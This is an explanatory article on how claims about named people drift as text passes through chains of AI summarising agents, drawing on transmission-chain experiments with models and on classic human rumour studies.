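# How claims about real people change as they pass through chains of language model agents

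## What is a chain of agents, and how is drift measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that receives a task and an input, and whose output may go to another agent, a tool such as a search engine, or a reader. Engineers often mean something narrower. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, emphasizes software that plans and acts over many steps with little human supervision. The broad sense suits the study of claims about people better, because a model that only shortens an article can already change what readers learn about someone in it.

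A chain forms when one agent's text becomes the next agent's input. Each step from one text to the next is a hop. Drift is any change in the claims about a person between the source and a later text. A summary that leaves out a person's denial has drifted even if every sentence in it is true.

### Where chains arise

News is the clearest example. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes reports that one model condenses, another rewrites and a third reformats for a different audience. The reader sees only the last version and has no easy way to tell how many steps separate it from the reporter's notes.

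Engineers call each hop inside a working system a handoff. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel and condense their findings for the lead agent. Anthropic reports that 5% of the system's use is research and fact-checking on people, places and organisations. Its engineers warn of a "game of telephone" and advise developers to let subagents save their work in shared files and pass on only a reference.

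A single assistant can also act as a chain. Many assistants keep notes between conversations and rewrite them as new material arrives, so a note about someone can go through several hops within one product. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) give an example from a benchmark of long conversations, where Sharon Brown aspires to set up a sports academy but the stored memory has her actively building one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) outlines how a user's mild preference could similarly grow stronger with each rewriting until the agent acts against what the user wanted.

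The loosest chains run through the open web. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) point out in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that as models write more of what people publish, other models will increasingly use that text as input. An article about a councillor may pass through a summariser, a content site and a chatbot's search results, and nobody keeps a record of the steps.

### The transmission chain as an experiment

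Researchers can rarely follow a claim through chains like these, so they build their own. The method is the transmission chain, in which each participant receives only the previous participant's version and passes on their own. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced it in 1932 with human participants, and it became a standard tool in the study of cultural evolution, which asks how information changes as people pass it on. Perez and colleagues took the design over for language models. One line describes it:

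text(t+1) = model(instruction, text(t))

Here text(0) is the source and t counts the hops. An experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers choose a source text and decide in advance which details in it they will follow.
2. They write one instruction, such as "summarise this", and keep it the same at every hop.
3. A fresh agent, with no memory of any other hop, receives the instruction and the source and writes its version.
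4. The next agent receives the same instruction and that version, and nothing else. This repeats for a set number of hops.
5. The researchers run the whole chain again from the same source, many times over.
6. They score the versions against the source. Scoring each version only against the one before it would hide a slow slide made of small steps.

The repetition in step 5 matters because models choose their words partly at random. Ghafouri and Ferrara treat each chain as one draw from a probability distribution, so an error in one chain may not recur in another. They ran 100 chains of 100 hops each with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, under an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". One of their sources was a 195-word news article they wrote for the experiment, about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with an invented director, councilman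 and mayor. Perez and colleagues ran five chains of 50 hops from each of 20 human-written texts, under instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A hop can also be a translation or a tool call, as in some of the earlier experiments listed in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026).

Perez and colleagues compared the texts after the first hop with those after each later hop on toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and often found significantly different distributions. A model's first summary is therefore a poor guide to the tenth, and testing many hops is worth the extra work. The texts keep changing partly because they can move towards an attractor, a state that repeated rewriting approaches whatever the starting point. However, none of those four properties measures whether an accusation still names the right person.

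The fixed design leaves out much of what happens in practice, where instructions differ from hop to hop and agents may look things up, but it isolates the effect of repetition. Extra control groups can separate that effect into its causes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) does this with 56 small puzzle worlds that contain no people. Eight agents took turns at a puzzle, and each inherited only a 300-character note from the one before. The chain learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. The gap disappeared when each new agent received the complete record, so changing agents did no harm by itself. When the notes stayed at 300 characters but each writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and a smaller part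 came from the notes being short.

### Kinds of change

Levelling is the loss of details as a story is retold. Sharpening is the growing emphasis on the few details that remain. Assimilation is the reshaping of a story to fit what the teller expects. Psychologists who studied rumour in the 1940s made these three terms standard. Invention is the appearance of a detail that the source neither states nor implies.

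Some of these terms require more evidence than others. One version of a text is enough to show that a detail was lost or added. Assimilation is a claim about why a detail changed, and a single change could be an accident. The claim becomes more credible when the same detail changes in the same direction across many replicate chains.

The loss of a hedge and the loss of attribution each need their own label, separate from levelling. A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "allegedly" or "may have". Attribution is wording that identifies who made the claim. Both losses remove words, as levelling does, but they can turn an accusation into a statement of fact even when the account of the event stays complete.

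Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, show that summaries can lose a claim's hedge or source while keeping the rest of its content, a difference that a single accuracy score would obscure. They simulated office work among agents, with no real people involved. In one workflow, a manager is leaning towards giving a customer a discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Of 146 first summaries, 137 removed the manager's hedge, and none misstated the scope of the deal. In another workflow, agents reviewed a contract. In 123 of 240 runs, the executive summary kept the risk warning but omitted the identity and qualifications of the reviewer who gave it.

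*Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term "provenance loss" for summaries that obscure a stored statement's source, time or later correction. Obscured corrections deserve attention when the statement is about a person, because the correction may be an acquittal.

### One claim, three hops

Mira Tolvane is an invented deputy treasurer, and the three retellings below are illustrations rather than results from an experiment.

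The source text reads, "Two former colleagues allege that deputy treasurer Mira Tolvane approved a 40,000-euro payment in 2021 without a second signature. She denies it. An audit is under way."

At hop 1, the text reads, "Deputy treasurer Mira Tolvane allegedly approved a 40,000-euro payment in 2021 without a second signature. She denies it. An audit is under way."

Hop 2: "An audit is under way after deputy treasurer Mira Tolvane approved a 40,000-euro payment without a second signature."

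Hop 3: "Auditors are investigating treasurer Mira Tolvane, who bypassed financial controls to approve a 40,000-euro payment to a contractor."

The source splits into ten units. The table compares each version with these units, and an extra row covers the one detail that matches nothing in the source.

| Unit | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: Mira Tolvane | kept | kept | kept |
| Role: deputy treasurer | kept | kept | altered |
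| Attribution: two former colleagues | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Hedge: the claim is an allegation | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Act: she approved a payment | kept | kept | kept |
| Amount: 40,000 euros | kept | kept | kept |
| Year: 2021 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Fault: no second signature | kept | kept | strengthened |
| Audit: under way | kept | kept | altered |
| Denial | kept | dropped | dropped |
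| Recipient: a contractor | – | – | invented |

Hop 1 looks harmless because "allegedly" keeps the hedge, but it no longer mentions the colleagues, so the reader can't ask who they are or why they left. Hop 2 does the most harm, though its changes are the least obvious. It adds no false details about the payment beyond those the source reported as allegations, but the word "after" treats her approval as fact, and her denial is gone. At hop 3, the missing signature becomes "bypassed financial controls" and the deputy becomes the treasurer. This version also adds a target for the audit and a recipient for the money. If many chains promoted her in the same way, that would suggest assimilation to a more familiar story about corrupt officials.

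Some of these codes are open to dispute. Changing "deputy treasurer" to "treasurer" removes a word, which looks like levelling, but it also gives her someone else's job. The hedge is a separate unit here, so a coder who recorded its loss and also marked the act as "strengthened" at hop 2 would count the same change twice. Researchers have to settle such rules before they look at the results.

### What each measure catches

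The table uses the most direct measure of drift, the survival of marked details. Only three of the ten units survive unchanged at hop 3. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in their library article and followed each through 100 hops, which shows what disappears and when. But a list drawn from the source doesn't include invented details, such as the contractor, so coders must look for those separately. The list can also miss a reversal of roles. This version keeps all eight details from the first sentence of the source but swaps the accuser and the accused: "Deputy treasurer Mira Tolvane alleges that two former colleagues approved a 40,000-euro payment in 2021 without a second signature."

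Liu and Zhao deal with this problem by listing the relations between facts as well as the facts, and they count a stored memory as supported only if every item on the list has support. In a controlled test, one of their checking models, Qwen, detected 16.5% of the unsupported relations when it looked at isolated claims and 60.8% when it judged each memory as a whole, which still left more than a third undetected.

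Drift can also be measured with factual questions. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had agents with assigned personas, such as a young parent or an investigative journalist, rewrite ten real news articles through 30 hops. An auditing model wrote ten factual questions about each article, then tried to answer them from every new version. The researchers prefer this to measures of word overlap or embedding similarity because those mix up changes in style with changes in fact, and because a failed question shows which fact went missing.

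Their scoring treats silence and falsehood the same, which is a serious weakness for claims about people. An answer scores 1 if the auditor can recover it correctly and 0 otherwise. For example, the auditor can't tell from hop 2 whether Tolvane denies the allegation, and would get the wrong answer from a version in which she confesses, but both cases score 0. Their method then labels any chain that loses more than three answers out of ten on average as "propaganda", so a short, honest summary could earn that label by leaving things out. Liu's design avoids this by grading each fact as right, wrong or absent. Liu and Zhao likewise assess support and contradiction separately.

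Embedding similarity needs no marked details at all. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means that the two lists point in almost the same direction. The measure takes little compute and works on any pair of texts, but topic and wording affect it strongly. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, similarity to the source fell only to about 0.78, although by then just 34% of the marked details survived and the text had shrunk from 195 words to about 50.

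The 27-word Tolvane text shows why. Deleting "She denies it" removes three words, attributing the payment to another official changes two, and turning "denies" into "admits" changes one. A faithful retelling in new words might replace nearly all 27. Any measure of wording will therefore rank the version with "admits" as closer to the source than the faithful retelling.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this with short software and clinical instructions. Reversed instructions shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, while faithful rewrites shared about 6%. Frias then tested a working safety check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed meaning. It caught none of 56 such changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, though the check raises an alarm only below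 0.60. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes it handled worst, which suggests that such checks may also miss changes to hedges. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grant money scored 0.96 against a slightly more emphatic copy, and the score rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) places swapped roles in the same family of errors.

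The two best embedding models in Frias's tests distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same amount of wording with the original. But the safety check still did no better than chance with one of these models installed, because natural paraphrases and natural reversals differ in how much wording they share with the original. Frias's test sets are small and come from a single project, so the exact figures may not carry over to news about people, though the mechanism probably does.

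A model can also act as judge and compare two texts directly. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, gave seven models pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in one sentence, and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. All seven penalised an inserted "not" most, a swapped name less, and a switch between "and" and "or" least, but their scores differed widely. For passages of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, while the older GPT-4o scored 16% that high. Scores also depended on the wording of the scoring instruction. One judge's average for negated passages was 81 under the original rubric, 91 when that rubric's score bands were removed, and 64 under a different rubric. A score of 92 from a judge like this is therefore weak evidence of whether a denial is still in the text.

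Judges are more useful when the question is narrow. Ma and colleagues had their judge score hedges, decision status, scope and other aspects one by one, and required a verbatim quotation for each verdict, which a person can check in seconds. Human coders remain the reference, at least for a sample. In Liu and Zhao's sample, human reviewers agreed with the model-made labels 96% of the time. But Aksoy and colleagues cite research on readers who overlook a changed meaning when it fits the surrounding story, so human coders may also fail to notice when a denial disappears from a story about misconduct.

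The best available way to measure drift in claims about people is to list marked units, with separate codes for hedges, attribution, roles and inventions, and have a human check part of the list. Similarity scores can show that a text has stayed on topic.

### Why claims about people need separate study

Most chain experiments measure how much information gets through. For a person described in the text, which words are lost can matter more than how many. The library article is little worse without the floor area, but losing three words from the text about Tolvane harms her a great deal, and an agent that confuses her with her accusers harms her more.

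A real name can also bring in what the model learned about that person in training. The model has probably trained on thousands of texts about a well-known politician, for example, and its summary may lean towards those texts. Theories of chained learning predict this kind of drift, away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. Liu filled the puzzle worlds with random pseudo-words so that no model could draw on its training, and the invented name Tolvane likewise has no such texts behind it. Experiments with invented people therefore show what rewriting does to a claim when the model has little to add from its training, and their results may understate the drift for famous people or for anyone who shares a famous person's name.

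The person a claim describes is also absent from the chain. In the simulated office of Ma and colleagues, errors about the discount arose in 96 of 150 runs, and later steps in the workflow caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. Agents there could also ask the approver whether the approval existed. No agent in Tolvane's chain can ask her about the claim. She may never see hop 2, and the agent that writes hop 3 has no sign that she denied anything.

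## How do people change a story about someone when they retell it?

Psychologists studied how accounts change along chains of people long before anyone studied chains of language models. Their laboratory experiments used stories about folk-tale characters and pictures of unnamed figures. Evidence about real people and events comes from field studies of rumour, which are fewer, and their findings differ from the laboratory results on some important points.

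### Bartlett's ghost story

William Stern was studying how messages change from one person to the next in 1902, but Frederic Bartlett's method became the model for later work. Each of Bartlett's participants read the previous version and wrote it out from memory after 15 to 30 minutes. He ran most of these experiments in Cambridge in the 1910s and published them in *Remembering* in 1932. Bartlett said he got the idea of a chain from his friend, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who suggested something like the parlour game "Russian Scandal".

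Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. A young man joins a war party, hears that he has been shot, feels nothing, and goes home to tell everyone about it. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett chose the tale because it was strange to English readers and likely to change a lot.

In one chain, small changes to the black thing built up. The early retellers had it rush or fly from the man's mouth. The next wrote that his soul "fled black from his mouth". In later versions his soul passed out, then his spirit left the world, and in the last he simply died. Each change made the story easier for an English reader to accept. Bartlett called this rationalisation, where the teller explains a puzzling detail by drawing on their own background. In the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, where he introduces the chain method,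 he notes that several influences on a single person's memory are already social in origin.

Bartlett also ran chains with newspaper items, arguments and drawings. Titles and proper names tended to drop out, and he wrote that "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions". Incidents changed places, descriptions turned into their opposites, and tellers reversed opinions. They added explanatory links to stories but dropped them from arguments. Any of these changes could seriously distort a claim about a real person. For example, an accusation can lose its original name and become attached to somebody else. Even people who followed cricket closely made almost every possible error when they retold a cricket report.

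*Remembering* contains whole chains but hardly any statistics, so it can't show how fast details disappear. A later experiment measured the loss by having 80 students, in 16 chains of five, retell the ghost story and a well-known urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker. Averaged over the five positions, their versions of the ghost story were 45% as long as the original but kept only 21% of its details, so length was a poor guide to how much of the story was left. They kept 24% of the legend's details. Across both stories, the half of the chains that wrote as if for a police officer kept 25% of the details, while the half that wrote as if for a friend kept 20%. The difference had disappeared by the fourth retelling, which suggests that care at each step delays the loss without preventing it.

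*Bartlett revisited* compares chains of people with a single person who recalls the same list of words repeatedly. The single person's recall stayed constant, but recall fell markedly when the list passed from one person to another, so time alone doesn't explain the loss either. Someone who repeats a story still has whatever they remember of the original, while the next person in a chain has only the retelling. Similarly, most of the loss in Liu's puzzle experiment with agents came from summarising summaries.

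### Allport and Postman's rumour experiments

The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied retelling because, after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, rumours spread through the United States faster than the government could deny them. Of 1,000 rumours collected around the country in 1942, 66% expressed hostility towards some group, such as the Army, Jews or Black Americans, and 25% expressed fear. Allport and Postman published their experiments in a 1945 article and a 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the article in full.

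The experiment worked as follows:

1. The experimenter projected a slide of a dramatic scene on a screen. Six or seven volunteers waited in another room.
2. The first volunteer came in and stood where the screen was out of sight. Someone who could see the slide described it, giving about twenty details.
3. A second volunteer came in, and the first told them everything they could about the picture.
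4. The first volunteer sat down, a third came in to hear the second, and so on to the end of the line.

All volunteers were told to report what they had heard as accurately as possible. More than forty groups took part, including college students, Army trainees, hospital patients, teachers, police officers and schoolchildren. An audience of 20 to 300 people watched and could compare each version with the slide.

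Levelling, the loss of detail, was the easiest change to measure. In a set of 11 experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, although almost no time passed between hearing the story and telling it. The loss was steepest at the start and then slowed, and the last two versions resembled each other more than any earlier pair did. Allport and Postman attributed the slowing to the shortness of what remained, since a brief statement is easy to repeat by rote. They noticed the same thing in wartime slogans. A claim about someone can therefore stop changing while it is still false, as with the false slogan "The Jews are evading the draft," which was short enough to pass from person to person unchanged.

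The 70% figure depends heavily on the setting. Volunteers in a control group with no audience gave, on average, twice as many details. It would be a mistake to treat 70% as a fixed rate of human forgetting and compare it with a language model's rate.

Allport and Postman used "sharpening" to mean the "selective perception, retention, and reporting of a limited number of details". They saw it as the other side of levelling, because whatever remains stands out more. Odd words tended to survive. One chain kept "remonstrating" from start to finish while losing details that mattered more to the story. Large figures multiplied, so that one man became four. Opening labels such as "this is a picture of a race riot" also tended to survive, and gave every later listener a way to understand the rest.

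Besides emphasis, their category included explanations that tellers added to make sense of a confused report. One volunteer, who had received a muddled account of a subway scene, concluded that there must have been an accident, and later tellers accepted the accident and built on it. A coder today would mark the accident as an invention. In another of their examples, a person drops out of the story altogether. The statement that a Mr. X bought a chicken on the black market last week for $1.50 a pound usually turns into a report that black-market chicken now costs $1.50 a pound.

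They explained which details went and which stayed by assimilation, which they described as an attractive force that the listener's habits, interests and sentiments exert on the story. In one picture a Red Cross truck was carrying explosives, but tellers usually said it carried medical supplies, as such a truck ought to. Tellers also moved a drugstore from the middle of a block to the corner. When police officers retold a scene with a policeman in it, the whole story came to centre on him and took his side. Tellers never added anything foreign to the scene, such as a ballet dancer or an apple pie. Their errors were hard to notice because they were more plausible than the truth.

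### Who held the razor

One of the slides showed a subway car in which a white man held a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with this picture, the final report put the razor in the Black man's hand. Several reports had him brandishing it or threatening the white man with it. Measures of wording miss this reversal of roles because the razor, the argument and both men are still in the story.

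"More than half" refers to chains, and it doesn't mean that more than half of the volunteers made the error. Once one teller moves the razor, everyone further down the line hears the wrong version and can repeat it faithfully. Suppose that each of six tellers has the same probability p of moving the razor, and that nobody ever moves it back. The share of chains that end with the wrong man is then

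1 − (1 − p)^6

which reaches one half when p is about 0.11. An error that only one teller in nine makes would be enough to produce the result. The 1945 article gives neither the number of experiments with this picture nor the point at which the razor changed hands, so the true rate per person is unknown. But the calculation shows why a modest bias matters in a chain, where the bias has a fresh chance to act at every hop and nothing pulls the story back.

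Allport and Postman thought that hatred or fear might explain some of the reversals, but that people with no hostility could make the same error by repeating a common stereotype about Black men and razors. People in other retelling chains also favor social, negative or stereotyped content.

Black volunteers changed the stories in a different direction, and almost never mentioned anyone's colour. One of them heard about a Black man in a zoot suit, a flamboyant style of the time, and added a hedge, passing on "a man wearing a zoot suit, possibly" Black. Allport and Postman took this as a motivated distortion, because the volunteer had an interest in playing down a racial caricature. So certainty doesn't always grow in retelling, and whether it grows or shrinks depends partly on who is telling the story.

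### How scholars retold the experiment

The razor study was itself distorted in retelling. Psychologists who study eyewitness testimony often cited it as evidence that racial stereotypes can make witnesses misperceive or misremember an event. Treadway and McCloskey documented these distortions in *Cite unseen* (1987). In *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (1989), they traced the claim about witnesses to inaccurate accounts of what Allport and Postman had done.

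The design supports them, because none of the volunteers was a witness. The first volunteer could not see the slide, and the only person who described the scene from sight was looking at it while talking. So the experiment shows what happens when people repeat what they hear, but it doesn't test what happens when people see a man with a razor and recall him later. Scholars had turned the listeners into witnesses, a change of role like the one in the story they were reporting. This change made the study more useful to anyone making a point about testimony in court.

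The story changed further in a psychology textbook. The caption of Macmillan's figure *Spreading Rumors* describes people who talked about the event in the picture to others, who told still others. It ends, "Eventually the man holding the razor was remembered as Black, not White." The caption omits the words "more than half," so a frequent result reads as if it always happened. It also omits the hidden screen, so a student could easily suppose that the first people to talk had seen the event.

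Researchers other than Allport and Postman had to run the experiment that the literature described. In *Rumours greatly exaggerated*, Boon and Davies (1987) showed 107 students a series of slides of a knifing between two men on the London Underground to test how stereotypes affect memory. Their subtitle calls the earlier work "Allport and Postman's apocryphal study".

Bartlett's findings changed in a similar way as others retold them. *Misremembering Bartlett* (Ost and Costall, 2002) collects accounts of his work from textbooks and specialist books, many of which credit him with discovering that memory is inherently unreliable. His experiments don't support a claim that strong, and he reported cases of accurate recall himself, including a woman who still knew two proper names from the ghost story ten years later. Bartlett was partly to blame, because he wrote in one place that remembering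 is "hardly ever really exact" and in another, more cautiously, that people reconstruct "far more generally than is commonly admitted". Later writers mostly kept the bolder version. Near the end of his life, he said he had never meant that literal recall was impossible, only that it needed special conditions.

These cases involve claims about what real, named people did. The tellers were careful and educated, and they didn't need to rely on memory because the original texts were in print the whole time. The claims still changed, apparently because many writers relied on someone else's summary instead of the original.

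### Do rumours shrink or grow?

Allport and Postman held that rumours become shorter "whether in the laboratory or in everyday life", contrary to the popular idea that they snowball. They also held that any exaggeration is nearly always a sharpening of something in the original. Their experiments support the claim about shortening in the laboratory, but for everyday life they had examples rather than measurements, and one of the examples counts against their view. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal in Massachusetts, New Englanders added a torpedo and thousands of nurses, turning the accident into a story about an attack on an American ship.

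Warren Peterson and Noel Gist tested the idea against a real case in *Rumor and Public Opinion* (1951). They studied the rumours in a community after the murder of a young babysitter, and found that they grew and branched into new variants. The rumours were about real local people, and the people spreading them badly wanted an explanation that nobody could give them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Allport and Postman counted the details in one version at each step, while Peterson and Gist looked at everything a community was saying. Both can be right. If ten neighbours each hear five details about a crime, pass on two of them, and add a guess about who did it, each version shrinks from five details to three, but the town gains up to ten new claims.

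In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a real group whose members lacked a clear explanation for something that had happened. When the issue was important, people passed the planted rumour on far more often and speculated far more about new ones. But the planted rumour showed "absolutely no indication of distortion". At least in this experiment, people added new stories alongside the old one rather than changing it.

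The distinction matters for chains of agents because most experiments with models pass a story along a single line, as in the laboratory studies. When a hundred agents separately rewrite a news article, the process is more like a story spreading through a town. Even if each summary contains less than the article, the summaries together may contain claims about a person that the reporter never made.

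Researchers also disagree about accuracy. Caplow (1947), in *Rumors in War*, found that rumours in army regiments during the Second World War were largely accurate. The same rumour kept circulating through the same network of soldiers, so it reached people who could correct it, often more than once. Distortion appeared mainly in statements containing numbers, which agrees with Bartlett's finding about names and numbers.

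Allport and Postman had expected real rumours to be less accurate than those in their experiment. They listed five ways in which the experiment differed from ordinary rumour: the audience, the instruction to be accurate, the lack of any chance to ask questions, the short delay and the weak motives. They argued that all of these except the lack of questions made retelling more accurate in the laboratory. But the real rumours in Caplow's study and in Schachter and Burdick's were more accurate than the experimental ones, so Allport and Postman probably underestimated how much being able to ask questions helps.

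Their definition of rumour also made the dispute hard to settle. They reserved the word for claims that circulate without "secure standards of evidence", and concluded that a rumour is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". When a report turned out to be true, they assumed that the tellers had been able to check it against something, such as a newspaper, and doubted that it still counted as a rumour. This definition almost rules out an accurate army rumour. Their point that stories stay more accurate when tellers can compare them with something outside the chain is still useful.

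### What keeps a retold story accurate

Memory is the most obvious limit on a human chain. Allport and Postman's volunteers had to remember about twenty spoken details after one hearing, and Bartlett's had to wait before they wrote. A language model has the previous version in front of it while it writes, so memory limits can't explain what it leaves out. It can run short of space in the output, as Liu's agents did with their 300-character notes, but somebody chose that limit. If a chain of models loses details as fast as a chain of people does, the losses may have different causes.

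The biggest difference between a conversation and the standard chain experiment, whether with people or models, is that listeners in a conversation can ask questions. Someone who hears that the deputy treasurer took money can ask who says so and whether anyone has asked her about it. The first question recovers the attribution, and the second may recover a denial.

A group can make a rumour more accurate by arguing over it. The psychologists Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia treat rumour as a group's attempt to work out what is going on. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (2007), they argue that rumours arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and help people make sense of them and manage risk. In Time's *Q&A* on gossip, DiFonzo says that a rumour has a fair chance of becoming accurate if people with diverse opinions discuss it actively, and a smaller chance if it circulates only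 among the like-minded. He made a similar point about networks in Live Science's *The Real Scoop on Rumors and Gossip*, which describes two false rumours about Bible-quoting in an American election campaign. By the end of the campaign, both Democrats and Republicans knew that the two rumours were false.

However, correction from outside doesn't convince everyone who hears it. On 20 February 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the official report had stated, and 68% said yes. Three days later, President Roosevelt denied the rumours in a broadcast. In a similar group of students questioned afterwards, about two thirds of those who had missed the speech still believed the rumours, compared with roughly 44% of those who knew of it. The students weren't randomly assigned to hear Roosevelt, so some of the gap may reflect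 other differences between the two groups. A private person who denies an accusation reaches far fewer people than a president does.

A teller's motives can make a story more accurate or less. Soldiers who want to know where their regiment is going next have a strong reason to get the story right. People who are anxious or angry may prefer a story that gives them someone to blame, and Allport and Postman thought that most rumours served to explain and relieve such feelings, whether or not the person blamed was guilty. Their experiment mostly excluded these motives, since no volunteer had any stake in the man with the razor. The reversal happened anyway, so a story can change in a way that harms someone even if no teller wishes them harm. This is probably the most important finding about human retelling for anyone thinking about models, because models have no grudge against the people they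 summarise.

Human gossips also risk being challenged if a story is too unlikely, which may be why additions to rumours tend to fit the scene. But plausibility is a poor guide to truth. People relying on it leave out absurd additions, but they have also changed a truckload of explosives into medical supplies. Passing on only what sounds right does little to protect a person who did something surprising or was surprisingly innocent.

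The social consequences of being wrong can also limit how much people change a story. Someone who spreads a false story about a neighbour may lose friends or have to face the neighbour, which are risks that an agent in the middle of a fixed chain does not run. Bartlett believed that a confident teller exaggerates in front of listeners of lower standing, while a dominating audience forces a more literal account. The students who wrote as if for a police officer kept more details, at least for the first three retellings, and Allport and Postman thought that having an audience made their volunteers more cautious. None of these experiments put a real reputation at risk, so they provide little evidence of how strong the restraint is in a village or an office.

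## Which facts about a named person survive repeated AI summaries?

Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a library article through chains of Gemini 3.0 Flash. The results show which details disappear first and what happens to three invented officials.

The researchers ran 100 chains of 100 hops from each source text. At every hop, a fresh agent received the same instruction to share the important parts. To test whether missing details come back when the model writes for people, they added a final step in which the model received the last version and had to "share it to a human reader, in one version". They used the same design in studies of facts, certainty, viewpoints, political arguments and emotion.

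### What was left of the article

The source article reports that the City of Riverside will spend $4.7 million to renovate three libraries. Library director Susan Park welcomes the plan, Councilman Robert Tran objects to it, and Mayor Elena Vasquez intends to sign it. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in advance, and an average of 8.8 (34%) remained after 100 hops. The final step for human readers changed that average by only 0.1. This is unsurprising because the last agent sees only the version passed to it and would have to guess a lost fact to restore it.

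The types of detail fared very differently. In the table, the half-life is the hop by which survival had fallen to 50%.

| Type | Marked details | Surviving at hop 100 | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | over 100 |
| Money | $4.7 million | over 50% | over 100 |
| Quantities | 3 libraries, 12,000 square feet, 35 jobs | over 50% | over 100 |
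| Dates | four dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Personal names | Park, Tran, Vasquez | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages | four survey and budget figures | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Duration | two years | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Quotations | one from Park, one from Tran | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims | one from each official | under 25% | 1 |
| Hedges | one from Tran, one from Vasquez | under 25% | 1 |

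All seven details in the last three rows are things the officials said or conceded, so the officials' words disappeared much sooner than their names. Park's "turning point for public education" and Tran's warning about cost overruns were among the first details lost. Hardly anyone would miss the floor area of the new library space, but it belongs to one of the most durable types.

### Do the names survive?

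For personal names, Ghafouri and Ferrara state only a range of 25% to 50% and plot the rest as a curve. The article named three officials, so the final texts named between 0.75 and 1.5 of them on average. Yet their summary of the study lists "key figures" among what persists, along with the place and the organisation.

Part of the explanation is how Ghafouri and Ferrara grouped the details. Before running the chains, they put personal names in a tier of "narrative anchors" with the place, the organisation and the sum of money. The published figures imply that between 46% and 67% of the tier's six details survived. Half of those details were names, and at most half of the names survived, so much of the tier's good result comes from Riverside and the $4.7 million. In their conclusion, Ghafouri and Ferrara list places, organisations and monetary figures as examples of anchors, but not people,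 which fits the results better.

An average survival rate for names also doesn't show whose names get dropped. If a source names a mayor and two other officials, the rate would be 33% if every chain kept only the mayor, or if each official had a one in three chance of being kept. A councilman who wants to know whether readers will hear of him needs to know which of these happened.

Names may become less frequent after just one AI summary. *Attention Flows* compares model-written summaries of novels with Wikipedia summaries, and the model-written ones contain fewer names per hundred words, including fewer names of people. The differences are small, and the people are fictional characters.

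In *Attention Flows* (2026), models used more names when they had the full text of the novel. An agent further down a chain lacks this access to the original.

### What happened to Robert Tran

In the source, Tran votes against the plan, calls the timeline unrealistic and thinks the budget is likely to increase. He points to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. Ghafouri and Ferrara print one of the final texts in full, and it doesn't mention Tran. It still includes the 6–3 vote, so a reader can tell that three people opposed the plan, but not who they were or what they said.

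His objection also survives, but it is no longer attributed to him. The narrator now says the project faces "a high probability of schedule delays" and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", so one politician's argument reads as an impersonal assessment of risk. The 40% figure also now refers to the new libraries instead of the old parks project.

Of the other officials, Park is missing. Vasquez is still named, probably because the plan awaits her signature, but her concern about competing priorities is gone. The start of construction is now dated 2024, a year the source doesn't give, which makes the project last 32 months instead of two years.

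The result is mixed for Tran, who gets no blame if the warning proves wrong and no credit if it proves right. The reader is worse off, because a warning from a plan's opponent calls for different scrutiny than a neutral forecast.

This text contains ten of the 26 marked details, if "three locations" counts as the three libraries. That count is above average, but it includes the 40%, which now describes the wrong project. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains delete information rather than replace it. The fall from 195 words to about 50 fits that conclusion, but the change to Tran's argument doesn't, because the chain replaced both its speaker and its meaning.

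### Most of the loss comes early

A figure of 34% after 100 hops sounds like slow wear. Suppose that every hop kept the same share r of the details. Then r^100 = 0.34, which makes r about 0.989, a loss of roughly 1% per hop. After 20 hops, the share remaining would be

0.34^(20/100) ≈ 0.81

or 21 of the 26 details. In the experiment, about two thirds of the details had already gone by then, which leaves around nine.

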